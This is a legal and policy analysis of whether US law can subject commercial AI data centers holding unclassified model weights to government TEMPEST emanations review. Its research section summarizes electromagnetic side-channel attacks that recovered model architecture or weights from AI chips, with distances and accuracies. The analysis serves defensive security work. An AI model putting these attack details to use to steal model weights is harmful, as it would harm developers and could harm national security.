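# Legal routes to government TEMPEST review of commercial AI data centers holding unclassified weights

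## What does a TEMPEST review examine, and why consider one for AI data centers?

TEMPEST is the US government's name for the study and control of compromising emanations, which are unintended electromagnetic, acoustic or other signals from equipment that could reveal the data it is processing. A computer gives off faint radio waves while it works, and its power draw varies with the calculation. An eavesdropper who picks up and interprets these signals may learn something about the data without logging in. In a TEMPEST review, a government specialist assesses whether that could happen at a particular facility and which countermeasures, if any, are worth taking. Countermeasures include shielding, filtering and separating cables, and controlling the surrounding space.

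The government designed TEMPEST reviews around classified information, but commercial AI data centers mostly hold model weights, the learned numbers that define a trained AI model, which are private and normally unclassified. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, so they are among the most valuable files that a developer (a company that trains frontier AI models) owns. Whether US law offers a way to bring such a data center under a TEMPEST review depends partly on what a review involves, and the case for wanting one depends on how much information AI hardware leaks.

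### How a review proceeds

The fullest public account of the procedure is *TEMPEST Countermeasures for Facilities* (1993), an instruction from NSTISSC, the interagency committee that then set security rules for national security systems. National security systems are federal information systems that serve military, intelligence or similar functions, including systems that contractors run for agencies. A newer instruction has replaced the 1993 one, but more recent government checklists follow the same outline.

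The first step is to decide whether TEMPEST applies. Defense Department inspectors look at the facility's location and the classification level of its data, following a June 2026 checklist item republished on the website STIG Viewer as *TEMPEST Countermeasures* (2026). TEMPEST considerations apply at every location outside the continental United States and at selected locations inside it. Where they apply, inspectors ask to see an assessment by a Certified TEMPEST Technical Authority (CTTA).

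A CTTA is a US government employee appointed by a department or agency, so a consultant on a developer's payroll cannot be one. NSTISSC also required approved training and three continuous years of technical experience in the field, including at least one year evaluating working facilities. The CTTA may validate a review instead of conducting it, so other people could do some of the fieldwork.

The applicant then describes the facility. For a SCIF (a room or building accredited for the most sensitive intelligence), the applicant does this through the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *SCIF TEMPEST Checklist*. The applicant supplies scale maps showing the distance in meters to the site boundary in each direction, and marks any area within 100 meters that foreign nationals occupy or foreign companies control and that the facility's own staff cannot readily enter. In a shared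 building, the applicant names the neighbors above, below and on the same floor. A floor plan shows the make, model and classification level of each machine that processes unencrypted national security information.

Much of the form covers metal that can carry a signal out of a room, such as telephone lines, power cables, alarm wires, water pipes and air ducts. The applicant traces each one to the point where it leaves and lists any filters on it. The filter questions don't apply to fiber-optic lines, because glass does not conduct electricity. The form also covers wall and ceiling materials, windows, existing shielding, and radio transmitters within three meters of the perimeter wall. The last item is the share of the facility's information at each classification level, from unclassified to Top Secret.

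The CTTA then weighs at least six factors. The first is location, meaning the distance to the establishments of countries that could mount a technical attack. The second and third are the volume and sensitivity of the information, and sensitivity also helps predict whether an adversary would make the effort. The fourth is perishability, because strategic information keeps its value longer than tactical information. The fifth is physical control, which includes guards, badges, alarms, the supervision of cleaners and repair workers, and parking near the building. The sixth is the equipment's TEMPEST profile, which consists of any data on how strongly that type of machine leaks and any test results from the site.

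The CTTA also determines the facility's inspectable space, which is the three-dimensional space around the equipment within which either eavesdropping is impractical or someone has legal authority to find and remove an eavesdropper's device. Distance can therefore substitute for shielding if guards control everything inside the fence and signals become too weak to reveal anything useful before they reach it.

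A review can end with no countermeasures, since NSTISSC stated that the duty to review does not imply a duty to install anything. A CTTA who sees a need for countermeasures recommends the most cost-effective measure that will contain the emanations within the inspectable space, and records its estimated cost. The FAA adopted the same cost-effectiveness rule in its TEMPEST order. An official designated by the head of the department or agency makes the decision on countermeasures. This arrangement depends on an agency being responsible for the facility, and a private data center may not have one.

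### What is public about the governing documents

Two documents from the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), the successor to the committee that wrote the 1993 instruction, now govern TEMPEST. The Defense Department checklist on STIG Viewer cites them as CNSS Policy 300, *National Policy on Control of Compromising Emanations* (April 2004), and CNSS Instruction 7000, *TEMPEST Countermeasures for Facilities* (May 2004), both "as amended". Outsiders know their contents mainly from agency documents that restate parts of the TEMPEST rules and from the 1993 instruction, which was the forerunner of Instruction 7000. The National Security Agency (NSA) released a redacted copy of the 1993 instruction after a freedom-of-information appeal.

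The redactions cover the parts that a developer would most want to read. The copy shows that NSTISSC sorted locations into high, medium and low threat environments, but the definitions and the lists of countries are mostly redacted. A 1995 cover memorandum explains that the NSA compiled one of those lists by picking countries that had shown hostile intentions toward US interests and were known to exploit compromising emanations. In the paragraph on facilities inside the United States, the legible text gives processing Top Secret information as one condition for action, but the alternative conditions are illegible.

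The surviving text shows that TEMPEST sometimes covers unclassified data. In high-threat locations abroad, the committee required a review of equipment processing information at every level, including unclassified. In medium-threat locations abroad, however, it ruled out countermeasures for facilities that process only unclassified information. In an emission security instruction, the U.S. Air Force also aimed to protect classified and "in some instances, unclassified but sensitive information", and left the description of those instances to a secret manual. These exceptions all concern the government's own work, and none of the public text describes a private company's data center on US soil.

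### The case for looking at AI data centers

The argument for extending reviews to AI starts with the value of the weights. RAND (2024), which drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, explained why a thief would prefer the weights to almost anything else in a data center. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights could run the model without the data or computing power used to train it, though he would still need the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers) and enough computing power to run it. RAND added that future models might pose risks significant enough to affect national security, which would give the public, as well as shareholders, a stake in the weights.

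RAND also defined five security levels, which rank defenses by the attackers they can withstand and are now a common scale in the industry. Level 1 stops amateurs. Level 3 is for criminal syndicates and insiders, Level 4 for most standard operations by leading state institutions, and Security Level 5 (SL5) for the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Thiergart (2025), co-lead of an industry task force on SL5, estimated in her May 2025 talk *Security* that most frontier labs were finishing Level 2 or settling into Level 3. She called the estimate informal.

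RAND wrote for companies securing themselves and left government action out of scope. For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025), the two founders of the consultancy Gladstone AI, interviewed more than 100 specialists. They recommend that developers of new frontier data centers work directly with intelligence and national security agencies on TEMPEST and similar threats from the design stage onward. They argue that only those agencies know what foreign services can do. They also believe that owners could not retrofit an existing facility to an adequate standard, so the original drawings should include shielded rooms, controlled zones and the distances between air ducts and sensitive equipment. For research offices, they favor new sites far from dense cities.

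A well-known objection, which Harris and Harris acknowledge, is that emanations carry little information per second and weights are enormous. RAND puts frontier models at terabytes, and an eavesdropper would need to collect about three million correct bits every second to get one terabyte in 30 days. The usual answer is that the eavesdropper would target something smaller, such as a decryption key, which may be only a few hundred bits long. But a key is useless without the encrypted file, which the attacker would still have to get out some other way.

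Harris and Harris go further and judge it plausible that some states could extract weights directly under certain conditions. The supporting passage is redacted, so readers without access to it cannot check the claim. The one indication Harris and Harris share is a live demonstration in which attackers used the power consumption of a small model's hardware to reconstruct the model's architecture, but not its weights.

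The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (February 2026) compared widely used security standards, including several from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), with the needs of a single-tenant site that trains frontier models. It found six gaps. One was that data center standards "rarely recommend sufficient emanations controls" outside classified environments. The other five, such as the protection of checkpoints (saved copies of a model in training), have more to do with everyday operations. As an interim fix, the report proposed tailoring NIST's existing catalog of controls to AI training clusters.

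### What researchers have measured

Public evidence on leakage from AI hardware has grown quickly. At the end of 2024, researchers at NC State used electromagnetic signals from a Google Edge TPU, a small commercial AI chip, to recover the layer settings of models running on it. Later work has targeted graphics processors (GPUs), the chips most AI data centers use, in some cases from greater distances.

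Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, achieved the longest range. Their system, ModelSpy, uses an antenna and receiver that fit in a backpack. Across five consumer GPUs, it identified the number and types of a model's layers with 97.6% accuracy and their settings with 94.0%. In distance tests on one card, accuracy on layers was above 86% at five meters and fell to 42% at seven. A concrete wall made little difference. A Wi-Fi access point one meter from the computer cut accuracy on layers from 97% to 88%.

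ModelSpy recovers only a model's architecture, and Xiao and colleagues state that weights were outside its scope. The work won a Distinguished Paper Award, according to Popular Science's *How hackers can break into AI servers with an off-the-shelf antenna*. That headline slightly overstates the experiment, since the team tested consumer graphics cards and left multi-GPU systems, which large models normally run on, to future work.

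So far, attackers have had to get much closer to recover weights. A survey, *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), describes an attack called BarraCUDA on the NVIDIA Jetson Nano, a small computer for robots and other devices. The attackers extracted weights, but they had physical access to the board, knew the model's architecture, chose its inputs and recorded for ten days with a probe beside the chip.

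Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, moved this work closer to data center practice by extracting weights from calculations on Tensor Cores, the specialized circuits that do most of the arithmetic in modern language models. The target was again a small board, the Jetson Orin Nano, running a two-layer network, with the probe at the chip. In a second experiment, they set an antenna 100 centimeters from a consumer RTX 4090 card, behind glass, while the card ran Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model. The signal depended on the weights. To show that an attacker might use it, they assumed seven weights were known and tried to identify the eighth from 5,106 candidates. After two million recordings, the correct value ranked near the top.

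That falls far short of stealing a model. Horvath and colleagues write that exploiting the distant signal is "not yet practical" and that extracting every layer remains a challenge even at close range. They point out that if a company has fine-tuned a publicly available model with a method that changes only a few weights, a thief needs only those few. This shortcut does not help against a frontier model whose weights are all secret.

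Information can also leak through power lines. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses this leakage to check declared AI workloads against the current a GPU draws. It does not aim to recover weights.

| Work | Hardware | Distance | What the researchers recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| BarraCUDA, in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* | Jetson Nano | Probe near the chip | Weights |
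| Horvath and colleagues, close range | Jetson Orin Nano | Probe at the chip | Weights of a two-layer network |
| Horvath and colleagues, longer range | RTX 4090 | 100 cm, through glass | Weight-related signal; partial identification of single weights |
| Xiao and colleagues | Five consumer GPUs | Up to 6 m, and through walls | Architecture |

Nobody has publicly shown that a full set of weights can be recovered from a working data center's emanations, and none of the experiments in the table took place in one. The published work does not establish how much harder it is to target a hall with thousands of accelerators, many of them working on pieces of the same model, than a single card on a bench. Classified research may have gone further, and a reviewer with access to it could judge the risk to be higher or lower than the published work suggests.

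### Cheaper ways to steal a model

Even if emanations could yield weights, a rational thief would try other methods first. Much of the evidence for this comes from Harris and Harris themselves. A former OpenAI researcher told them about two vulnerabilities, one that gave access to the weights of the lab's most valuable model and another that would have let any employee copy weights off the servers undetected. He said both went unaddressed for months. Thiergart noted that some researchers still kept weights on their laptops, and recalled a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents on chip design. RAND counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, that had already leaked irreversibly.

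For a developer at Level 2 or 3, this objection seems right, and money spent on shielding would probably do more good in network security or staff vetting. The objection weakens as the developer closes off other routes to the weights. RAND's recommendations for SL5 include storing weights on a completely isolated network and taking advanced measures against side channels, the broader family of leaks that includes emanations. An attacker who can no longer reach the weights through a network has more reason to invest in an antenna, or in a maintenance worker who will carry one inside. Xiao and colleagues imagine an attack of the second kind, in which someone posing as maintenance staff walks down a corridor with the equipment in a backpack. A wide perimeter doesn't prevent this, which is one reason a CTTA looks at the supervision of visitors as well as the distance to the fence.

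Emanations are also harder to fix later than most other weaknesses, because a developer can patch software next month but cannot easily move a wall. Harris and Harris may overstate how little an owner can do later, since metal shielding would stop the long-range signal that Horvath and colleagues measured, and government reviews have always covered existing buildings as well as planned ones. Still, advice is cheapest to follow before construction. The public evidence supports asking a qualified person to look at a frontier data center early, but it does not yet support requiring shielded halls. Agreeing to a review does not commit anyone to shielding, since the review can find that nothing is necessary.

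### An illustrative facility

The legal routes are easier to compare against a concrete case, such as a hypothetical campus in the United States that draws 100 megawatts and has four data halls. Its only tenant is a developer that trains and runs its own frontier models there, much like the single-tenant site that the Foundation for American Innovation analyzed. The weights are unclassified, and neither the campus nor the developer does any classified work. Foreign investors hold minority stakes in the developer, and the staff come from several countries.

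This campus would do well on some of the CTTA's factors. It has a fence, guards and no neighbors behind a shared wall, so its inspectable space could be large. Other answers would be unusual for a form meant for intelligence facilities. ODNI asks about foreign nationals within 100 meters, and some of the people running the machines here would be foreign nationals. All of the information would be unclassified. Its perishability would be hard to judge, because a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars today may be worth far less once its successor appears. No agency has appointed a CTTA for the site or an official to receive the CTTA's recommendations.

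## Does existing federal authority reach private unclassified weights?

Existing federal authority is not enough to require TEMPEST review of the illustrative campus. Federal officials can require protection against emanations for systems that an agency runs or that someone else runs on its behalf, but the developer runs this campus for itself. Officials also cannot gain that authority by classifying the weights as Secret, because the classification rules cover only information that the government owns, produces or controls. Two statutes let the government impose secrecy on purely private work, but one covers nuclear information and the other patent applications, and both are poorly suited to a general-purpose AI model.

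### Where NSA's authority comes from

CNSS Policy 300 and Instruction 7000, the two documents that govern TEMPEST, can apply only as far as the presidential directive behind them allows. For almost 36 years that was National Security Directive 42, which the government released in part as the National Security Council's *National Policy for the Security of National Security Telecommunications and Information Systems* (1990). It made the director of the NSA the National Manager, who evaluates the security of national security systems across the government and approves standards for them. TEMPEST was part of that job because the directive counted "emission security" among the measures that protect a system. The CNSS's *NONSTOP Evaluation Standard* (2002), a redacted document and one of the few emanation standards available to the public, opens with a foreword from the National Manager.

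Directive 42 also limited this authority. Agencies had to make their contractors secure any national security systems the contractors operated, but paragraph 10(d) ruled out setting policy for "systems other than national security systems", so the directive did not cover a company's own computers.

President Trump rescinded Directive 42 in June 2026 and replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026). The definitions in NSPM-12 no longer mention emission security, but the director of the NSA remains the National Manager and may still examine national security systems and evaluate their "vulnerability to foreign interception and exploitation", which closely describes a TEMPEST review. The director must first advise the chief information officer of the agency that owns or operates the system. In an emergency, the director can order an agency head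 to take any lawful action to protect a system, including one that another organization runs for the agency, but the order goes to the agency, not the company. The illustrative campus has no responsible agency, so the director would have no chief information officer to advise and no agency head to order.

The TEMPEST documents may soon change. In NSPM-12, the White House gave the CNSS 90 days to review all of its policies and another 90 days to rescind or harmonize the ones it selects. If the committee uses all of that time, it will finish in December 2026. It could rewrite Policy 300 but could not extend it to systems outside the committee's authority.

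Other recent directives have given the NSA a larger role in AI without giving it authority to enter developers' buildings. Under Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the NSA's director decides which AI models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government early access under a voluntary framework. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing of new models and gives no power to inspect a data center. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, notes that the administration had not published its framework as of mid-October. His title suggests that developers may have less choice in practice than on paper, but pressure over a model's release does not give the government legal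 authority over the building that houses the model.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued three days after the executive order, directs the NSA and several departments to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies". These partnerships could include work to improve the physical security of data centers. The NSA's recent advice to industry is also voluntary. In October, the NSA (2026) helped issue guidance on incidents during AI training and evaluation, which "strongly" encouraged organizations to adopt the practices.

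### What counts as a national security system

The National Manager's powers depend on the definition of "national security system" in section 3552(b)(6) of title 44 of the U.S. Code (2020), which sets two requirements. The system must be operated by an agency, a contractor of an agency, or another organization acting on an agency's behalf. It must also serve one of five national security functions or operate under procedures for classified information.

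NSPM-12 adds two groups of systems from section 3553(e) of the same title. One group is operated by the Defense Department, or by a contractor or other entity on its behalf, and the other is operated by or for an intelligence agency in the same way. Both groups include only systems that process information whose compromise would have a debilitating impact on the organization's mission. Congress originally described these groups to assign oversight of systems outside the main definition. Before NSPM-12, it had also grouped them with national security systems in a provision that requires the National Manager to update cybersecurity requirements at least every two years.

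| What makes a system qualify, if it has the right operator | The illustrative campus |
|---|---|
| Its function involves intelligence activities | No; it trains and serves the developer's own models |
| Its function involves cryptologic activities related to national security | No; it encrypts its own files, as any business might |
| Its function involves command and control of military forces | No |
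| Its function involves equipment that is an integral part of a weapon | No |
| It is critical to the direct fulfillment of military or intelligence missions | Not today, but this could change if an agency came to depend on the models |
| Procedures for classified information protect it at all times | No; the developer's own rules protect the weights |
| It processes information whose compromise would debilitate a defense or intelligence mission | Arguable for the most capable models |

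The campus falls outside the definition whichever row is considered, because the developer operates it for itself. The definition does not cover every computer whose compromise would be bad for the country, a standard that many privately owned power stations would also meet. The last row therefore does not apply just because the theft of a frontier model would hurt the military badly, though someone might reasonably argue that it does.

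The rows show that classification is only one way to qualify as a national security system. The computer in a missile is part of such a system even if all its software is unclassified. NIST's *national security system* glossary entry includes an exception to the mission-critical category for routine administration, such as payroll and logistics, but none for unclassified data. So if one of the campus's four data halls ran an unclassified model under contract for a military command, and the command's operations depended on it, the system in that hall could qualify. The other three halls would not qualify just because they are on the same campus.

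An official might try to use one ambiguity in the statute's wording. The statute refers to a system operated "by a contractor of an agency, or other organization on behalf of an agency", and it's unclear whether "on behalf of" applies to contractors or only to other organizations. If it applies only to other organizations, a developer that sells an agency a few chatbot subscriptions becomes "a contractor of an agency", and all of its systems pass the operator test. The official would then only need to argue that the training campus is critical to a military mission.

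The narrower reading is more persuasive. Under the broad one, an airline that flies soldiers under contract might have its entire reservation system placed under NSA oversight. Practitioners also seem to assume the narrow reading. The National Law Review's *New Presidential Memorandum Imposes Sweeping Cybersecurity Requirements on National Security Systems* (2026) describes the affected companies as contractors that operate national security systems "on behalf of a federal agency".

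National security system status would not guarantee a TEMPEST review, because the public rules do not call for reviews of unclassified systems inside the United States. The status would give the government the authority to ask for a review, but the CNSS or the agency concerned would still have to decide that unclassified weights warrant one.

### Why an official cannot classify a company's weights

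Much of this analysis would change if the weights were classified. Executive Order 13526, the White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), sets the rules for classifying information. It is still in force. *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026), a post from the Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees the classification system, described it in August as the order that defines those rules. No replacement has appeared publicly.

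Section 1.1 of the order sets four conditions for classifying something for the first time:

- An official with original classification authority must make the decision.
- The government must own the information, have produced it or had someone produce it, or have it under its control.
- The information must fall into one of the order's categories.
- The official must be able to identify or describe damage to national security that could reasonably follow from unauthorized disclosure.

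Frontier weights could plausibly meet three of these conditions. The President has given many officials classification authority, the categories include "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security", and an official could easily describe what a hostile state might do with a stolen model. The obstacle is the condition on ownership and control, because the developer owns the weights and produced them with its own money for its own purposes.

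This leaves control, which section 6.1 of the order defines as the authority of the agency that originates information, or of its successor, to regulate access to it. This definition is narrower than the ordinary meaning of the word, which could include the government's power to stop a company from sending certain technology abroad. No agency originated the weights of a commercial model, so an export official who restricts who may receive them is regulating someone else's information. If that were enough, the government could classify any privately developed product on an export control list, and the ownership condition would mean very little.

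It is harder to judge who controls the weights when the government holds a copy. Under Executive Order 14409, a developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, with protections for the developer's confidentiality and intellectual property. Those terms suggest that the developer keeps control of its weights and lends access to them. The government can certainly classify its own test results. It could probably also classify a version that a developer fine-tunes for an agency on classified data, because that version is information produced for the government and may reveal the data. Neither step would classify the original weights stored on the campus.

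Under NSPM-11, the White House wants agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable the AI systems that military missions depend on, or materially modify them without the government's knowledge and approval. A veto over changes gives an agency some control over a model in the everyday sense, but it does not give the agency authority over who may see the weights, and it applies only to the copy the agency uses. A contract that let an agency approve everyone with access to the weights would come much closer to control in the legal sense, although the agency would still not have originated them.

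The President could rewrite the order to remove the condition, since the order is not a statute. Officials could then classify private weights, but that would not settle what the company must do as a result. The classification system works mainly through people who have accepted its duties, such as government employees and cleared contractors. Compelling a developer that has not accepted those duties to build shielded rooms would probably require authority from Congress.

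### Could weights be nuclear secrets?

Congress has already dropped the ownership condition for one subject, atomic energy. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Restricted Data means all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. The definition applies regardless of who wrote the data or paid for the work. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is classified from the moment it exists, without anyone deciding to classify it.

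The government has used this power against private parties, though rarely. In 1979 it persuaded a federal court in Wisconsin to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The author had no security clearance and said he had relied on public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no appeals court ruled on whether the born-secret doctrine is constitutional. In 2001 the Department of Energy classified privately generated information about a laser process that the Australian company Silex Systems had developed for enriching uranium. This is the closest thing to a precedent for classifying a company's technology, but it concerned a process for making nuclear material.

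One could argue that model weights should be treated as Restricted Data. A frontier model has learned from an enormous amount of physics and engineering text, and with the right prompts it might produce details of weapon design that the government has never declassified. If so, the argument goes, the weights must contain those details in some form, just as an encrypted document contains its text, and the statute covers data in any form.

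The argument that weights contain classified information is strongest for memorization. If a leaked weapon drawing ended up in the training data and the model can reproduce it, the weights hold a copy of the drawing, and it is hard to see why storing it as numbers should matter. The argument is weaker for a model that can derive a design by reasoning from public physics, since a talented physicist may be able to do the same and nobody treats the physicist as classified. The government might reply that the design becomes Restricted Data as soon as the model writes it down. That seems right under the born-secret doctrine, but it applies to the output and leaves open whether the weights are also Restricted Data.

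Proof would also be awkward, because the department would have to show that the model's answers are correct and go beyond what the government has declassified, without confirming any secrets. If it succeeded, the whole file would become Restricted Data, since the developer could not separate the sensitive details from the rest of the weights. Every employee with access to the file would need government authorization, and copies could no longer be kept on ordinary commercial servers. The developer would have strong reasons to remove the knowledge by filtering its training data and retraining, and the department would have strong reasons to accept that, since its aim is to contain weapon designs.

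For these reasons, the Atomic Energy Act could matter for a model trained on nuclear weapons work but is an unlikely route for a general-purpose model. Applying the Act also would not make the campus a national security system, because the developer would still be operating it for its own purposes. The Department of Energy would have to require protection through its own rules for private holders of Restricted Data. Those rules protect nuclear information, so they would not cover a model whose value lies in writing software or planning cyberattacks.

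### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also applies to private inventions in which the government owns no share. When someone applies for a US patent, the Patent and Trademark Office can show the application to defense agencies. If one of them concludes that publication would harm national security, the office must withhold the patent and order the applicant to keep the invention secret. An order lasts up to a year, and agencies can renew it. An inventor who violates an order can lose the patent rights and face prosecution. Inventors can seek compensation for losses caused by an order.

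Such an order could cover a new training method or chip design if the developer describes it in a patent application. It would not cover weights that the developer never files. Developers have little reason to file weights, which consist of billions of numbers and are poorly suited to a patent specification. A patent also requires publishing how an invention works in exchange for legal protection, so a company that wants to keep its weights secret can choose not to apply.

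The order also does little to secure a building. It mainly forbids disclosure, and it gives no CTTA the right to inspect a data hall. One type of order does link to the classified system. It lets an applicant that already has a security agreement with the Defense Department handle the invention under the NISPOM, the rulebook for classified information held by contractors. The developer in the example has no such agreement, and signing one would be a more direct route to a review than the patent.

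### The 1980s attempt to extend NSA's role

The boundary around national security systems is partly the result of a political fight. In September 1984 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*. It created the structure that Directive 42 later inherited, with a steering group of senior officials, an executive agent, and the NSA's director as national manager. Directive 145 differed from Directive 42 in its reach. It gave the NSA control over all government computer systems that held "sensitive but unclassified" information, according to *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity and AI* (2025), a history from the Electronic Privacy Information Center.

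Even this directive gave the government no power to compel private companies. Where protecting a non-government system would serve the national interest, the White House wrote that the private sector "shall be encouraged and assisted" to do it.

A second policy in October 1986 caused more alarm. John Poindexter, the national security adviser and chair of the steering group the White House had set up two years earlier, defined sensitive information broadly enough to include economic, industrial and technological data as well as military matters. EPIC describes the policy as extending the NSA's authority to non-government computers. That description may be too broad, since the policy's title referred only to federal systems, though it also applied to contractors who handled the government's sensitive information. But companies had reason to expect the government to go further. Defense and intelligence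 officials had been visiting firms that sold access to databases of published, unclassified material, including Mead Data Central, the owner of Lexis and Nexis, to ask about their foreign users. The companies did not want to police their customers, and they objected to the idea that public facts could become sensitive once someone collected enough of them in one place.

Jack Brooks, who chaired the House Government Operations Committee, was the main critic in Congress. He objected to a military intelligence agency taking charge of civilian information, and to the White House arranging this by directive. The administration withdrew the 1986 policy in March 1987, during the hearings. Congress then passed the Computer Security Act of 1987, which made the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, responsible for the security of unclassified civilian government systems and limited the NSA to giving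 technical advice on them. The Act also barred reading it as authority for an agency to restrict the use or sale of privately owned information. Directive 42, issued in 1990, was explicitly limited to national security systems. Later statutes have replaced most of the 1987 Act but kept the division of labor between NIST and the NSA.

Given this history, extending TEMPEST to commercial AI by presidential memorandum alone would be risky. Directives expanded the NSA's role in 1984 and 1986, and Congress cut it back within about three years. A memorandum that declared private weights "sensitive" and put the NSA in charge of them would invite the same objections from a much larger industry. Some objections would be stronger now, because an intelligence agency's specialists would be measuring signals in data centers that process many people's private conversations. That would raise surveillance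 questions that a database of newspaper articles did not.

The comparison is weak in other respects. Database companies sold access to their information, so security restrictions threatened their business. Developers of closed models already try to keep their weights secret, and a review of shielding and cable routes would not restrict which customers they serve. The 1987 Act also dealt with who sets the rules for federal computers. It did not forbid the NSA to help a company that asks, and NSPM-11 now directs the agency to look for companies that will ask for that help.

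## Would a facility clearance trigger a TEMPEST review?

A facility clearance would not by itself trigger a TEMPEST review of the illustrative campus. A clearance is a finding that a company is eligible for access to classified information, and some cleared companies keep no classified material in their own buildings. A review becomes likely when a contract puts classified data on a company's equipment and the contracting agency is concerned about emanations from that equipment. The review covers the equipment that handles the classified data, so it would not cover the commercial weights elsewhere on the campus.

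The *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), 32 CFR part 117, sets the rules on clearances. A company needs several separate approvals, and TEMPEST comes up only after most of them.

### From a sponsor to a review

Under the NISPOM, a developer cannot apply for its own facility clearance, so a contracting activity or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it. The developer must also need access to classified information to take part in a contract or agreement, although that need can arise as early as the bidding stage. A developer that only wants government specialists to check its shielding does not meet this requirement.

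If the Defense Department sponsored the developer, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) would handle the clearance. DCSA also handles clearances for other agencies that have agreements with the department. It checks that the company is organized under US law and located in the United States, has a record of lawful conduct, and employs enough cleared people to run its security program. DCSA processes a parent company and a subsidiary separately, so a developer could put its government work in a subsidiary. If DCSA decides that the parent also needs a clearance, it must be at least as high as the subsidiary's.

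DCSA also looks for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). The developer reports its foreign ties on a standard form, and DCSA decides whether a foreign interest could direct the developer in a way that exposes classified information or harms work on a classified contract. If so, the developer stays ineligible until it takes measures that satisfy DCSA.

The senior manager with ultimate authority over the facility, the facility security officer and the head of the insider threat program each need a personal clearance at the same level as the company's clearance. DCSA can require clearances for other people who influence the company's management, or let the board formally exclude them from classified information. A foreign director could therefore stay on the board, as long as the position gives no power to harm classified work.

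Even with a facility clearance, the developer cannot keep classified documents on the campus without a separate storage approval. That approval depends on whether the developer can safeguard the material in approved safes, vaults or secure rooms. To process classified data on its own computers, the developer also needs an authorization for the information system. The developer documents and tests the system's security controls, and a government official decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

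The contracting activity sets out the security requirements for the work on DD Form 254, which it attaches to the contract. Under the Department of Defense's *Instructions for Completing DD Form 254* (2018), Item 1 gives the clearance level and the highest level of classified material the contractor will store at its own facility. The storage entry is "None" if the contractor's staff will see classified material only at a government site or another contractor's site. Item 8 lists the locations for classified work, and naming a location confines the work to it. Item 11 has a yes-or-no box for a TEMPEST requirement. If the contracting activity marks "yes", it gives the details elsewhere in the form or the contract.

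The CTTA would then follow the same steps as at a government building. But there might be no review, since TEMPEST considerations apply only at selected US locations, and a company with a modest amount of Secret work may never deal with a CTTA.

### Where the route ends for unclassified weights

The illustrative developer fails at the first step because no agency has classified work for it. Even if it obtained a clearance for an unrelated contract, such as one to send a few engineers to analyze classified reports at a military base, its commercial weights would fall outside the NISPOM.

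Under section 117.17(a)(1)(iii) of the Code of Federal Regulations, a contract for work that requires no access to classified information "is not a classified contract within the meaning of this rule", even if the contractor has to protect controlled unclassified information (CUI), the government's category for sensitive but unclassified information. The provision concerns subcontracts, but the regulation's general definition of a classified contract leads to the same result.

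Section 117.18(f) makes the same distinction for computers. A contractor whose system holds CUI must follow the security terms in its contract, but those terms are "outside the requirements of the NISPOM". A company's private files therefore do not bring a system under the NISPOM, since even the government's own sensitive information does not.

This limit also applies during DCSA's security reviews, whose purpose is to check how the contractor protects classified information. DCSA may examine all areas under the contractor's control, and it may arrive unannounced, so an inspector could walk through the commercial halls. But an inspector who noticed an unfiltered power line beside the commercial servers would have no basis in the NISPOM for ordering the developer to filter it.

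For companies with foreign ties, the FOCI rules give the government a broader power to impose any safeguard it considers necessary to prevent unauthorized access to classified information and harm to classified contracts. An official might argue that a foreign state with stolen weights could study the model for weaknesses, which would harm a classified contract that relies on the same model. The concern is reasonable, but a developer would have good grounds to object that a provision about foreign owners was being used to deal with eavesdropping by outsiders.

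Section 117.13(f) covers information that a cleared contractor develops on its own. If the developer believed that its weights might deserve classification, it would have to ask the interested agency to decide. Meanwhile, it would have to protect every copy on the campus as though it were classified, which could be very disruptive. The provision should not apply to ordinary commercial weights, because eligible information must incorporate classified information that the contractor received earlier. The section also repeats the condition on government ownership or control that keeps officials from classifying private weights in general.

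### What happened to the manual's TEMPEST section

The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual* (2006) included a short section of TEMPEST rules for contractors in chapter 11. Part 117, which replaced the manual in 2021, has no such section, and the word TEMPEST does not appear in its provisions. Even its definition of communications security, a field that traditionally includes emission security, refers only to information derived from government telecommunications.

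| Subject | 2006 manual | Current part 117 |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionality | Countermeasures had to be in proportion to the threat and to the damage that a leak would cause | No equivalent |
| Written requirements | The contracting activity had to identify TEMPEST countermeasures in writing | The contracting activity must supply written security requirements, but the rule does not mention TEMPEST |
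| Approvals | The agency overseeing the contractor's security had to approve TEMPEST requirements inside the United States; contractors needed government approval to impose them on subcontractors | No equivalent |
| Costs | The contractor could charge the cost of required countermeasures directly to the contract | No equivalent |

After the change, contractors still have TEMPEST duties if the contracting activity includes them in the contract. The Department of Defense describes a completed DD Form 254 as the principal authorized means of giving a contractor its security requirements, and the form includes a TEMPEST box. DoD Manual 5220.32 contains procedures for the department's own contracting offices, so it can affect what those offices require, but the contractor must meet the requirements they put in its contract.

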